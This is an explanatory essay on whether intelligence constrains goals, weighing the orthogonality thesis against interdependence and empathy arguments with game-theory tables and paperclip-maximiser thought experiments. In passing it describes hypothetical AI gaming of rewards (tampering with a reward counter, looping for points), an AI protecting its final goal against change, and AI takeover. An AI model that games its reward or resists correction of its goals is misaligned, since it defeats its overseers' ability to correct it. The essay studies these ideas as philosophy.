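# Does understanding interdependence limit the goals an intelligent agent can rationally pursue?

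## What does it mean to say that intelligence constrains goals?

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether greater intelligence limits what an agent can want. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, a company or an AI system. It pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help it achieve the final ones. For someone who takes a dull job to pay for a boat, the job is an instrumental goal and sailing is a final goal.

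The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go together with more or less any final goal. The stock illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is brilliant at everything it does and has the single final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. One objection to the thesis, the interdependence argument, starts from the fact that agents need each other:

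1. To achieve goals in a complicated world, an agent needs an accurate model of that world.
2. The world is a network of agents who depend on one another, so an accurate model includes the agent's own dependence on the rest.
3. An agent with a narrow goal damages the network on which it depends, and so undermines its own pursuit.
4. A sufficiently intelligent agent foresees this and therefore pursues the global optimum, meaning what is best for the whole network.

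*Intelligence Entails Ethics* (Morari, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of this argument. It stops a little short of the last step, concluding that an intelligent system must care about "the integrity of the systems one is embedded in". In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) draw on Buddhist thought for the idea that an AI which understands interdependence will put everyone's well-being first. In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, Morris (2025) expects an AI's efforts to improve itself to lead it to cooperate with humans.

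### Intelligence and dependence

The answer depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word. Some opponents of the thesis use a broader definition. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, includes self-doubt and a grasp of how everything connects, so a machine that cannot question its goal is not intelligent, even if it can run many factories. A commenter replied that an AI with goals that are bad for humans "is not making an intellectual mistake". Calling such a machine unintelligent would not make it any less capable, and Bostrom prefers the narrower sense because it is the one that helps to predict what a system will do.

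Morari anticipates the complaint about definitions and claims to keep the standard one, asking only what it takes to satisfy it. On this view, a system able to reshape the world must represent the world, including itself, and must use what it knows to guide what it does. A smoker who knows the risks and smokes anyway is poorly integrated and, to that extent, unintelligent. But the smoker's knowledge and actions conflict because the smoker presumably wants to live. An agent that knows its plans will ruin others, and has no wish to spare them, can carry out those plans without any such conflict.

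The premise about dependence is better supported. Network interdependence means that each agent's results depend on what many others do, directly or through chains of effects. Antikythera's *10 Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, compares city dwellers to the cells of a body, since neither can survive alone. An electromagnetic pulse that destroyed the electronics of the United States would now soon cause mass death. It would not have been catastrophic in 1924, when only half of American households had electricity. The Pirahã of the Amazon, who can feed themselves from the jungle without tools, would hardly be affected by one today.

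So dependence comes in degrees and can change, but the argument works only if it stays strong for the most capable agents in the network. Morari says it must. On this view, the only way to learn how some natural processes, such as weather and evolution, will turn out is to let them run, so no agent, however powerful, could absorb or replace its whole environment. Even if that is right, an agent could depend on natural processes without needing human beings.

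### The prisoner's dilemma

When results depend on other people's choices, an agent's skill alone does not determine how well it does. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine three rival AI reservation systems in San Francisco that learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Although each system does its own job flawlessly, restaurants respond by overbooking, pricing algorithms react to demand that does not exist, and fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables.

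Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A network may have several equilibria, some far better for its members than others. Trivedi and colleagues write that intelligence "does not dissolve this problem" and may make it worse, because more capable agents exploit opportunities faster and so upset existing arrangements sooner.

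The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example of the difficulty. Two players, Ann and Bob, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other to a choice. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the payoffs capture everything the players care about. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her either way, and the same is true for Bob, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

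Both players can read the whole table, know that the other can too, and see exactly how their results depend on each other. A more intelligent player would have nothing more to discover about this network. On the standard analysis, the players therefore understand their interdependence completely and still do not reach an outcome that both prefer. Repeated play or enforceable promises would change the incentives by changing the situation, not the players' understanding of it.

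### Best by what measure?

Even agents who wanted to pursue the global optimum would first have to decide what it was. Take three agents and three possible outcomes:

| Outcome (agents 1, 2, 3) | Agent 1's result | Total welfare | Worst-off agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 1) | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| (6, 6, 2) | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 12 | 4 |

Agent 1 does best under (10, 1, 1). Total welfare, the sum of the agents' results, is highest under (6, 6, 2), and the worst-off agent does best under (4, 4, 4). The economist's test of efficiency can't decide among these outcomes. An outcome fails that test only if some alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. All three pass, because every move from one to another makes at least one agent worse off.

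Total welfare depends on a prior decision about units. If we count each point of agent 3's results three times, on the ground that agent 3 needs it more, the totals become 14, 18 and 20, and (4, 4, 4) now has the highest total. An agent could fill in every column of the table correctly and still not learn from it which column it should care about.

*NAEL* (2025), a proposed ethical logic for AI agents, at least writes its measure down. The agents are to minimise a "global" quantity:

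$$G = F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_N + E$$

Here $F_1$ to $F_N$ are the expected free energies of the $N$ agents, and $E$ is uncertainty about the environment. An agent's free energy roughly measures how badly its observations fit its model of the world, and the expected value averages this over the agent's beliefs. The formula's designers chose to give every agent equal weight and to add the environment as a separate term. A system built this way would pursue the formula's optimum because its designers put it there, not because it had inferred that goal from the fact that agents depend on one another.

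*The Superwisdom Thesis*, another LessWrong essay, treats "optimization principles" as a single objective standard that any superintelligence would recognise. Its examples include the sphere, which encloses the most volume for its surface area, and the hexagonal tiling, which divides a plane into equal areas with the least boundary. Each is optimal by its stated measure, but a sphere is a poor shape for containers that must stack without gaps. The essay also offers a broader criterion, that valuable things create or sustain complex systems, but a mathematician can accept these geometric results without caring about complexity.

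### Better search or a different goal

Much of the interdependence argument's appeal comes from confusing two kinds of improvement. We can represent every possible plan as a point on a map, where height shows how well the plan serves the agent's goal. A short-sighted planner climbs until every small step leads downhill, which may leave it on a minor hill. A better planner looks farther and finds a higher peak.

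Suppose a paperclip maximiser can strip a mine this year for 100 tonnes of paperclips and leave it ruined, or work it carefully for 60 tonnes a year over ten years. The careful plan yields 600 tonnes, so a good planner spares the mine, and looks after the miners too if it needs them. It has learned that narrow greed is self-defeating, as the argument predicts. But its goal is still to make paperclips, and if machines later dig more cheaply than people, equally good planning will lead it to get rid of the miners.

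Skill at maximizing paperclips gives an agent no reason to maximize total welfare instead. Better search can even reduce total welfare. Suppose agent 1 in the table above cares only about its own result and knows only of the outcomes (6, 6, 2) and (4, 4, 4). It chooses (6, 6, 2). Then it discovers (10, 1, 1) and switches, which raises its own result from 6 to 10 and lowers the total from 14 to 12.

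A change of goal can make cooperating the better choice for Ann and Bob, which insight could not do. If both want the highest total, each values mutual cooperation at 6, a lone defection by either player at 5 and mutual defection at 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other does, by 6 to 5 if the other cooperates and by 5 to 2 if the other defects. Their actions have the same consequences as before, and only their final goals have changed.

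*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws the same distinction, reserving "intelligence" for the ability to optimise within a goal and "wisdom" for the ability to question it. Bostrom gives a reason to expect agents to keep their final goals even as they learn and revise their instrumental ones. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has an instrumental reason to protect it. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

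Morari tries to avoid this by denying that a complex system can have a single goal. Morari argues that any large goal must break down into subgoals, and that these will conflict, as when one department of a company cuts costs while another raises quality. The system then needs something like ethics to resolve the conflicts. But cutting costs and raising quality are both instrumental goals here, so the company can resolve the conflict by working out which mix brings in more profit.

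Laukkonen and colleagues are more cautious than their opening claim suggests. They warn of "cold wisdom", in which a system understands interdependence as a concept but shows no compassion. They propose building in "boundless care" separately, because insight alone may not motivate a system to care. In taking this sensible precaution, they concede most of what the orthogonality thesis requires.

### Four meanings of "constrain"

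People who say that intelligence constrains goals may mean that some combinations of intelligence and goal are impossible, that some goals are irrational to hold, that some goals are unlikely to arise or last, or that agents with different goals end up behaving alike. Evidence for one of these claims can give no support to another.

The boldest claim is that a highly intelligent agent could not have certain goals. Morari calls the paperclip maximiser "a logical contradiction", and in *Why superintelligence is necessarily empathetic*, White argues from what it takes to model other minds that a superintelligence without empathy is "a contradiction in terms". The orthogonality thesis directly denies this claim, with small exceptions. Bostrom grants that a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent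 for long. A single coherent description of a highly intelligent agent with a narrow goal would refute the claim that such an agent is impossible, but showing that such agents would be rare, foolish or short-lived would not support it.

A goal might be possible and still irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no position on whether this indifference is irrational, and points out only that the man could be a faultless planner. Similarly, a proof that it is irrational to live for paperclips would not settle whether a brilliant planner could do so.

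Claims about which goals are likely to arise or last need a different sort of evidence, about how particular agents come to exist and what happens to them afterwards. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the orthogonality thesis remains logically possible. But it calls the thesis "almost certainly wrong" as a prediction about superintelligence descended from language models, because these models acquire their values from the same human text as their knowledge. In *scaling alignment*, the AI company Softmax sets out to study how interdependent individuals come to share the goal of their group's flourishing, as the cells of a body do. Softmax also expects agents to start out unaligned and to need to learn this shared goal.

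In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that a real-world intelligence without built-in values is somewhere between improbable and impossible. It would have no way of telling which of countless possible consequences were worth considering (the frame problem), and no physical computer could check them all. If the argument works, a capable agent needs some values to steer its attention. The argument does not depend on relations between agents, and it would need a further step to show that the values must favour the whole network.

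The remaining possibility, that intelligent agents behave similarly, is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones, such as staying in existence, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the claim that power is among them. Morari accepts this reasoning and wants to add preserving one's environment to these shared goals. On that version of the interdependence argument, an intelligent agent looks after the network for as long as it needs the network, whatever its final goal.

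Agents that help others for instrumental reasons and agents that care about them can be hard to distinguish from the outside. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) discusses an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success to help the group. It asks whether this is evidence that the agents valued the others for their own sake. They may equally have helped as a means to something else. To find out, one would have to see whether they kept helping once it was no longer useful to them.

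## How is the orthogonality thesis defended?

Most defences of the orthogonality thesis are meant to show only that a highly intelligent agent with a narrow goal could exist, but some defenders also argue that the narrow goal would not handicap the agent.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Almost every point represents a possible agent, including one whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom warns against dismissing such a goal as absurd because it doesn't fit the human minds we know. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different personalities, yet their brains were nearly identical. Artificial minds could differ from both far more than the two differed from each other.

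The main argument for the thesis is that planning works the same way whatever the goal. An opponent might answer that some beliefs motivate by themselves. Perhaps nobody can fully grasp that suffering is bad without wanting to prevent it, in which case any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to want to prevent it. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate, this objection fails, but Bostrom does not rely on Hume.

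Even if the belief does motivate, a paperclip maximiser might feel some pull towards preventing suffering but still make paperclips whenever the two conflicted, because its standing desire for paperclips was much stronger. Bostrom adds that an agent might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the motivating beliefs, or might steer events towards a goal without having anything like human beliefs and desires.

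In the reply about standing desires, the agent is still weakly motivated to prevent suffering, so it no longer cares only about paperclips and would prevent suffering when doing so didn't mean making fewer paperclips. The reply also fails against anyone who thinks that moral beliefs always outweigh other motives. But that opponent needs a much stronger premise than the one Bostrom set out to answer, and Bostrom could still use his other two replies.

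### From ideal agents to real ones

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower thesis: highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical formula for an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but in theory it does about as well as any agent can.

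A designer can attach a reward to any goal that a machine can measure, and the formula works the same way whatever the reward is for. Armstrong therefore concludes that the thesis seems true at the theoretical limit.

AIXI gives the orthogonality thesis only limited support. An AIXI agent that gets a reward for each paperclip is pursuing the reward, and would tamper with the counter if that earned it more. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, makes a similar point about a computable version of AIXI. Designers could easily give that version a goal about its own sensory data, but not one about creating huge diamonds in the outside world. The formula also treats the agent as separate from its environment, so nothing in the environment can starve it or switch it off. Such an agent does not depend on a network, so it is not the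 kind of agent the interdependence argument is about.

Armstrong next extends the argument to agents that could physically exist. He imagines an AIXI-like designer with unlimited resources that is told to build a real machine to pursue some goal G. The designer would produce the most effective machine that physics allows, and that machine could exist even though the designer could not. But this shows only that there is a best possible machine for pursuing G, which might still be rather stupid. To rule that out, we need some reason to think that physical limits don't restrict the intelligence of paperclip makers more than that of other agents.

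Armstrong shifts the burden of proof by listing what a denier of the thesis must accept. If no capable agent could have goal G, then a human society with a million years, vast resources and strong motivation could not design one, and neither training nor evolution could produce one. The society could not even pursue G effectively itself, which Armstrong thinks runs against everything we know about human nature. Human societies have pursued some terrible goals very competently. He admits that these consequences all follow from the original denial and illustrate how strong it is. They are not independent evidence, but they do make the denial hard to believe.

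A critic could say that the members of such a society would pursue G only as a means, perhaps because somebody was threatening them. Armstrong answers that the threat could be built into the AI itself, with one part of the program checking progress towards G and punishing the rest when progress slows. The rest may care only about avoiding punishment, but the system as a whole works for G. Since people will do almost anything under threat of death, this design greatly widens the range of goals that a human-level AI could serve.

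For superhuman AI, he adds an argument about oracles, which are systems that accurately answer questions about the world. If we had a superintelligent oracle, we could connect it to an ordinary AI with goal G. The ordinary AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the one that served G best. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must also deny that anyone could build the oracle. A critic might reply that a truly intelligent oracle would refuse to help with a bad goal. But then the oracle would have to lose its skill at prediction as soon as its designers removed its inclination to refuse, and it is hard to see why it would.

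Armstrong also asks how all superintelligences could end up with the same few goals when their makers wanted something else. Makers who expected this would try to prevent it. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that humans could build, not to have proved it.

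Some evidence about which agents can be built comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some video-game systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. If we treat a goal as a pattern in behaviour, as Dung does, skill and goals already vary independently in these systems.

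Dung argues that to undermine the thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Heylighen attempts something similar, arguing that living things learn what they need to know to survive and flourish, so their intelligence involves values from the start. He also argues that decision theory simply assumes that knowledge and values are separate. That is a fair complaint about agents that designers specify with a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Armstrong sees the problem too, and says that the thesis would be trivially true of such agents. But Heylighen's point about evolution concerns how animals became intelligent, and it does not show whether a machine could learn the same things while pursuing some other reward. Dung leaves open whether developers could teach the full range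 of real-world skills regardless of the reward they used. If they could not, broad competence would limit the goals an agent could have.

### Payment for paperclips

Arbital argues that wanting paperclips need not make an agent any less capable. Suppose that aliens credibly offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for plans that produced more. We would also remember to grow food and eat it, since starving people make no paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions about how to make them.

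If $N$ is the number of paperclips and $\pi$ is a plan, an agent that wants only the money looks for the plan with the highest expected payment, while an agent that wants only paperclips looks for the plan with the highest expected number:

$$\max_\pi \; E[1{,}000{,}000 \times N \mid \pi] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi \; E[N \mid \pi]$$

Multiplying every plan's score by a million does not change which plan ranks first, so the unpaid agent can work out anything the paid agent can.

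This supports more than the weak form of the thesis, which on Arbital is the claim that at least one possible agent optimises for paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, and that the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself. The strong form allows that some goals are impossible for any agent, however much it is paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But it would be false if an agent that valued paperclips had to avoid noticing how pointless they are, and this blind spot made it a worse planner than someone making them for money.

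The article also tests whether such arguments prove too much. There are so many possible minds that some presumably believe that 2 + 2 = 5. We would expect those minds to be bad at a lot of things, so the number of possible minds does little to show that a paperclip maximiser could be competent. The payment argument is stronger because an engineer who loves paperclips can still get every sum right, while one who thinks that 2 + 2 = 5 will order the wrong amount of steel.

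In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects to Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis. Yudkowsky suggests counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could think at least 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, and match its technology. Christiano considers 99% far too high even if the threshold were 50% efficiency, though he might then call the thesis "very likely". He also thinks that if some goals do handicap an agent, human values are more likely to be among them than maximising paperclips. So if the thesis is false, that could be bad for humans, and it would not necessarily favour the good of the whole.

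### Why an agent would keep its goal

The payment argument assumes that the agent keeps wanting paperclips, but the agent might think about its goal and choose a better one. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon ask why a machine able to work out anything relevant would not reflect on its own goals.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that an intelligent agent might well reflect on its goals, but would need some standard for comparing them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether to devote itself to preserving ecosystems instead. It still has its original goal, so it asks which choice will lead to more paperclips, and that is usually to keep the goal it has. Arbital's example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and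 can foresee what he would do after taking it.

This reasoning assumes that an agent judges future outcomes by its present goal. For example, an agent that wants paperclips makes ten a day and has ten days left. It can keep its goal and make 100 paperclips, or switch to wanting thumbtacks after the first day and make ten paperclips and 90 thumbtacks. Judged by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 100 and switching scores 10. If the agent instead scored each day by the goal it will have on that day, both options would score 100, and switching to a goal that is very easy to satisfy might score even higher.

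In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formally analyze self-modification in agents that learn from reward. They conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of the changes and judges the future by its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly shows that an agent that compares its options in this way, and changes itself only for a definite gain, will not choose to alter its utility function.

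The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't rise above its goal and see that preserving ecosystems was worthier. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something better by some further standard. This answer is a little too convenient, since a defender could redescribe any change of goal the same way, but it does point to a gap in the interdependence argument. If learning how ecosystems work leads an agent to value them for their own sake, the agent must already have been disposed to respond that way. The argument does not show that every intelligent agent would have this disposition.

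People often let their goals drift. Bostrom suggests that this is often because we do not know exactly what our goals are. He also mentions people who decide to have a child, expecting to love it later in a way they cannot yet feel. He allows that an agent might want to become more compassionate, or might drop part of its goal because storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. Other agents can also give it a reason to change its goals, for example by making threats.

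Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, arguing that it is not irrational to abandon a goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but will lose the desire overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, ignores the button, and does something else on the second day. She worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second, so she never failed to pursue a goal that she had at the time. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies that Marian's mistake was to ignore the button, because she still wanted a blue wall at that point and needed to press the button to get one.

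The critic is right if wanting a blue wall means caring whether the wall ends up blue. Southan and colleagues could be right about an agent that cares only about acting on whatever goals it has at the moment. They do not predict that AIs will abandon their goals, and they accept that an AI might keep them for other reasons. Even if an agent can stop pursuing paperclips without being irrational, it can then pursue thumbtacks just as rationally as the welfare of the network.

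### Versions of the thesis

Writers define the "strong" and "weak" forms of the orthogonality thesis in different ways. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) define the weak form as the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible with some environment, and the strong form as the claim that it is compatible with every environment. They accept the weak form for an agent far more powerful than any other, but argue that the strong form fails where an agent has to worry about how others will treat it.

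Critics also complain that some people start by claiming that strange goals are possible and end up claiming that they are likely. The word "orthogonal" encourages this, because many readers take it to mean "uncorrelated". Two traits can be correlated even when every combination of them is possible. A polo player can be poor, for example, though most are rich. Bostrom says explicitly that the thesis does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal we like. He also thinks it would probably be easier to build one that only calculates digits of pi than one that values human welfare, but this claim needs separate support. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, treats the two issues separately. It states first that a superintelligence could in principle have any final goal, and then that current methods can in practice produce an enormous variety of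 them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes the cautious claim that being very capable doesn't guarantee that an AI will have any particular final goal.

| Version | What it claims | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | Some possible agent combines high intelligence with almost any given goal | Bostrom's replies about motivation; Armstrong's ideal agents and his consequences of denial; for trained systems, Dung's examples |
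| No added difficulty (Arbital's strong form) | Having the goal does not make the agent any less capable of achieving it | The payment argument, with goal protection to answer the worry about reflection |
| Some environment (Miller and colleagues' weak form) | Almost any pairing can persist somewhere | The arguments for possibility, plus goal protection in an agent without powerful rivals |
| Every environment (Miller and colleagues' strong form) | Almost any pairing can persist anywhere | None of these arguments, and Miller and colleagues give counterexamples |
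| Likely in practice | The AI systems people build will probably have strange or harmful goals | None of the arguments from possibility; it needs evidence about how developers train AI |

The strongest version of the interdependence argument is that a superintelligence with a narrow goal is a contradiction. That claim conflicts with the first row. A critic who says only that such agents are unlikely can accept at least the first three rows, and possibly the fourth.

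### The exceptions

Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he makes an exception for agents that want to be stupid, and he adds that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become brilliant. The same goes for an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be stupid.

Other goals are too complex even for an intelligent agent to pursue. Armstrong imagines a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, and another that the agent would need twenty years to check each time it wondered what it was trying to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, allows for this exception in *AGI ruin*, which says that intelligence can in principle serve "any compact goal".

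Goals that undermine themselves are another exception. Certain systems of reasoning have a "Gödel statement", which is true but which the system cannot prove. In Armstrong's example, an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. Getting more intelligent would not help, because the statement it had to prove would change too. Arbital mentions the goal of making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. Armstrong does not count a goal as an exception merely because it is impossible to achieve, since an intelligent agent can still try. Mathematicians, for example, have occasionally looked for a proof that classical logic is inconsistent.

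Wanting paperclips does not belong on this list. The goal itself does not involve destroying the network that the agent needs, and, as with the mine, a good planner spares whatever it still needs. Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi would likewise cooperate with humans as long as doing so got it more digits.

Even a plan that kills the agent can be a good way to achieve its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser depends on a network of factories and can make one million more paperclips if it keeps them running. If it melts the factories down, it gets three million at once but stops working for good. Judged by the maximiser's own goal, melting them down is the better plan. If it could run long enough to make more than three million, it would look after the factories instead.

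A goal of destroying the network is closer to the exceptions, because an agent that achieved it would not last, much like an agent that wants to be stupid. But the agent could be highly intelligent until it achieved its goal, just as a guided missile does not fail when it blows itself up. The only clear candidate for an exception is a goal that requires the network both to survive and to disappear, such as making paperclips out of all the miners while keeping the same miners at work. That goal would contradict itself even if the agent depended on nobody.

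If the network's other members can detect a destructive goal and are strong enough to stop any agent that has one, the combination of high intelligence and that goal will not last long there. This would be a counterexample to the claim that almost any combination of intelligence and goal can persist in every environment. The same agent might do well where it had no rivals, or where nobody could detect its goal.

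## Does an accurate model of other agents give a reason to care about them?

An agent that depends on people has to predict what they will do, so it needs to know something about what they believe, want and fear. Some opponents of the orthogonality thesis think that an agent who understood other minds well enough would have to care about them. If they are right, only agents with a poor understanding of the world could have a final goal that gives no weight to anyone else.

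### The Empathy Constraint

Aaron White, the founder of an AI company, calls this claim the Empathy Constraint and argues for it in five steps:

1. Intelligence consists in modelling the world, so a highly intelligent system needs a highly accurate model.
2. The world is full of agents, so the model must predict what they will do, even in situations the system has never met.
3. For complicated agents, the best way to do this is to simulate how they think and what they experience.
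4. Such a simulation has the same structure as human empathy.
5. A system that models suffering in detail, because suffering affects what people do, and then gives it no weight in its decisions, is incoherent.

The reason for the third step is that minds are harder to predict than rocks. We can measure a falling rock from outside, but a person's behaviour depends on beliefs and desires that nobody can observe directly, and people also try to predict whoever is predicting them. White argues that a list of someone's past reactions is little use in a new situation, so a good predictor must model the process that produces them. AI video generators learn only from images, yet they can show a convincing look of fear in a scene unlike any in their training data, so they must have captured some of the structure that connects situations with feelings. They fit the later steps less well, because they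 can depict fear very well without doing anything to relieve it.

It is also unclear how much an agent must simulate people in order to predict them. A life insurer can predict how many of its customers will die this year without imagining any of their lives. White considers a similar objection about con artists, who read their victims expertly and rob them anyway. White replies that a con artist needs only a partial model, good enough to manipulate the victim, while a superintelligence has to predict people in every kind of situation. That may be true of a system with unlimited computing power, but a real one would simulate people in detail only when the details changed what it should do. If it did simulate the people around it in full, including their suffering, the argument would then depend on its last step.

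### A paperclip maker with workers

Suppose an AI runs a factory and its only final goal is to make paperclips. If it treats its workers well, they make 100 boxes a day. Harsh treatment would raise nominal output to 120, but the AI knows that distressed workers make mistakes and stay at home, which would cut output to 96. So it treats them well. Later it finds machines that can make 110 boxes a day without workers, and it dismisses everyone.

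| Option | Nominal output | Loss from distress | Boxes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat workers well | 100 | None | 100 |
| Treat workers harshly | 120 | 20% | 96 |
| Use machines | 110 | None | 110 |

The AI fully accounted for distress in its predictions. If it had left distress out, it would have expected 120 boxes from harsh treatment and got 96, which is the kind of error White warns about. But distress mattered to the AI only because it affected the number of paperclips. If distress had cut output by 10 per cent instead of 20, harsh treatment would have produced 108 boxes, and the AI would have chosen it while knowing just as much about what the workers were going through.

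A second AI might make the same predictions but also care about the workers for their own sake. If it would give up 15 boxes a day to spare them the hardship of losing their jobs, it scores the machines at 110 − 15 = 95 and keeps the workers, who score 100. The two AIs agree about every fact, including how much the workers would suffer. They differ only in that the first would not give up any paperclips to prevent that suffering.

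White says of a system without empathy that "its utility function contradicts its world model". But the first AI believes that distress lowers output and ranks its options by output, and the belief doesn't contradict the ranking. The ranking is also consistent in itself, since it puts 110 above 100 and 100 above 96, and never puts 96 above 110. A good planner must weigh distress as a cause of lost output, which makes the charge of incoherence seem plausible, but the planner doesn't have to count distress as bad in itself.

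If everything that mattered for prediction had to matter in itself, a steelmaker who studied rust would have to care about the rust for its own sake. White replies that a weather model need not include concern for hurricanes, because a hurricane is not an agent and so there is nothing there to care about. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the inner lives of agents deserve concern, which the argument was supposed to establish. A torturer can also pass the coherence test, since he models suffering in detail and gives it enormous weight as something to increase.

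The argument from dependence likewise gives an agent a reason to look after others only while it needs them. Morari accepts that this concern is "accurate self-interested reasoning" and not altruism. Reason may also require agents to be impartial between their own ends and other people's, but an agent would not learn of such a requirement by getting better at predicting its workers.

### Knowing and feeling

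Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others think and feel, from affective empathy, which is feeling some of it oneself. The paperclip maker has cognitive empathy but may have no affective empathy, so someone might object that it doesn't really know what distress is. White says that the argument from prediction establishes only a need for cognitive empathy, but claims that a coherent system would act empathetically whether or not it felt anything. The factory example shows that such a system might not act empathetically.

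Psychopathy is the usual example of cognitive empathy without affective empathy. Psychologists generally find that people with strong psychopathic traits are about as good as others at working out what someone believes or intends, but react less to signs of fear or pain. They also seem to be somewhat worse at recognising fear, so White could say that their models of others are incomplete. But an incomplete model can still include the fact that people don't want to be in pain. A commenter on *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers* asks whether the problem with psychopaths is really that they aren't clever enough to know this.

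The transhumanist philosopher David Pearce argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) that sociopaths know their victims suffer but do not represent the suffering as it is for the victim. He calls this "an intellectual failure to grasp an objective feature of the natural world" and thinks that ordinary people share it to some extent. The blog Qualia Computing later republished the passage as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019). In the talk *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce complains that IQ tests are "mind-blind" because they ignore the ability to read other minds, which he credits with our species' success.

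Pearce models a better mind on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. He says a "full-spectrum superintelligence" would have a far more powerful version of this and feel everyone's pain as its own. He concludes that it could not wantonly hurt anyone.

If we can know what pain is like only by feeling it, an AI that feels nothing lacks some knowledge. But we would need a further argument to show that this knowledge would help it make paperclips. Nor does Pearce think that such an AI would be harmless. He regards digital computers as "zombies", meaning that they have no experiences, and accepts that somebody could program one to fill the world with bliss or misery without it having any idea of the significance of what it was doing. A defender of his view in the comments agrees that a zombie AI could take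 over the world. Pearce's claim is therefore about a richer kind of intelligence than Bostrom's, and it does not rule out the paperclip maker.

Even feeling other people's pain might not lead to helping them. Someone who can't bear the sound of a crying child may comfort the child or leave the room. An AI that felt its workers' distress could dismiss and stop monitoring them, or switch off the part of itself that hurt. Pearce's superintelligence would be kinder, but it would not necessarily preserve the existing network. Pearce doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to stay in our present form, and suggests that it might rebuild each of us as "a blissful smart angel".

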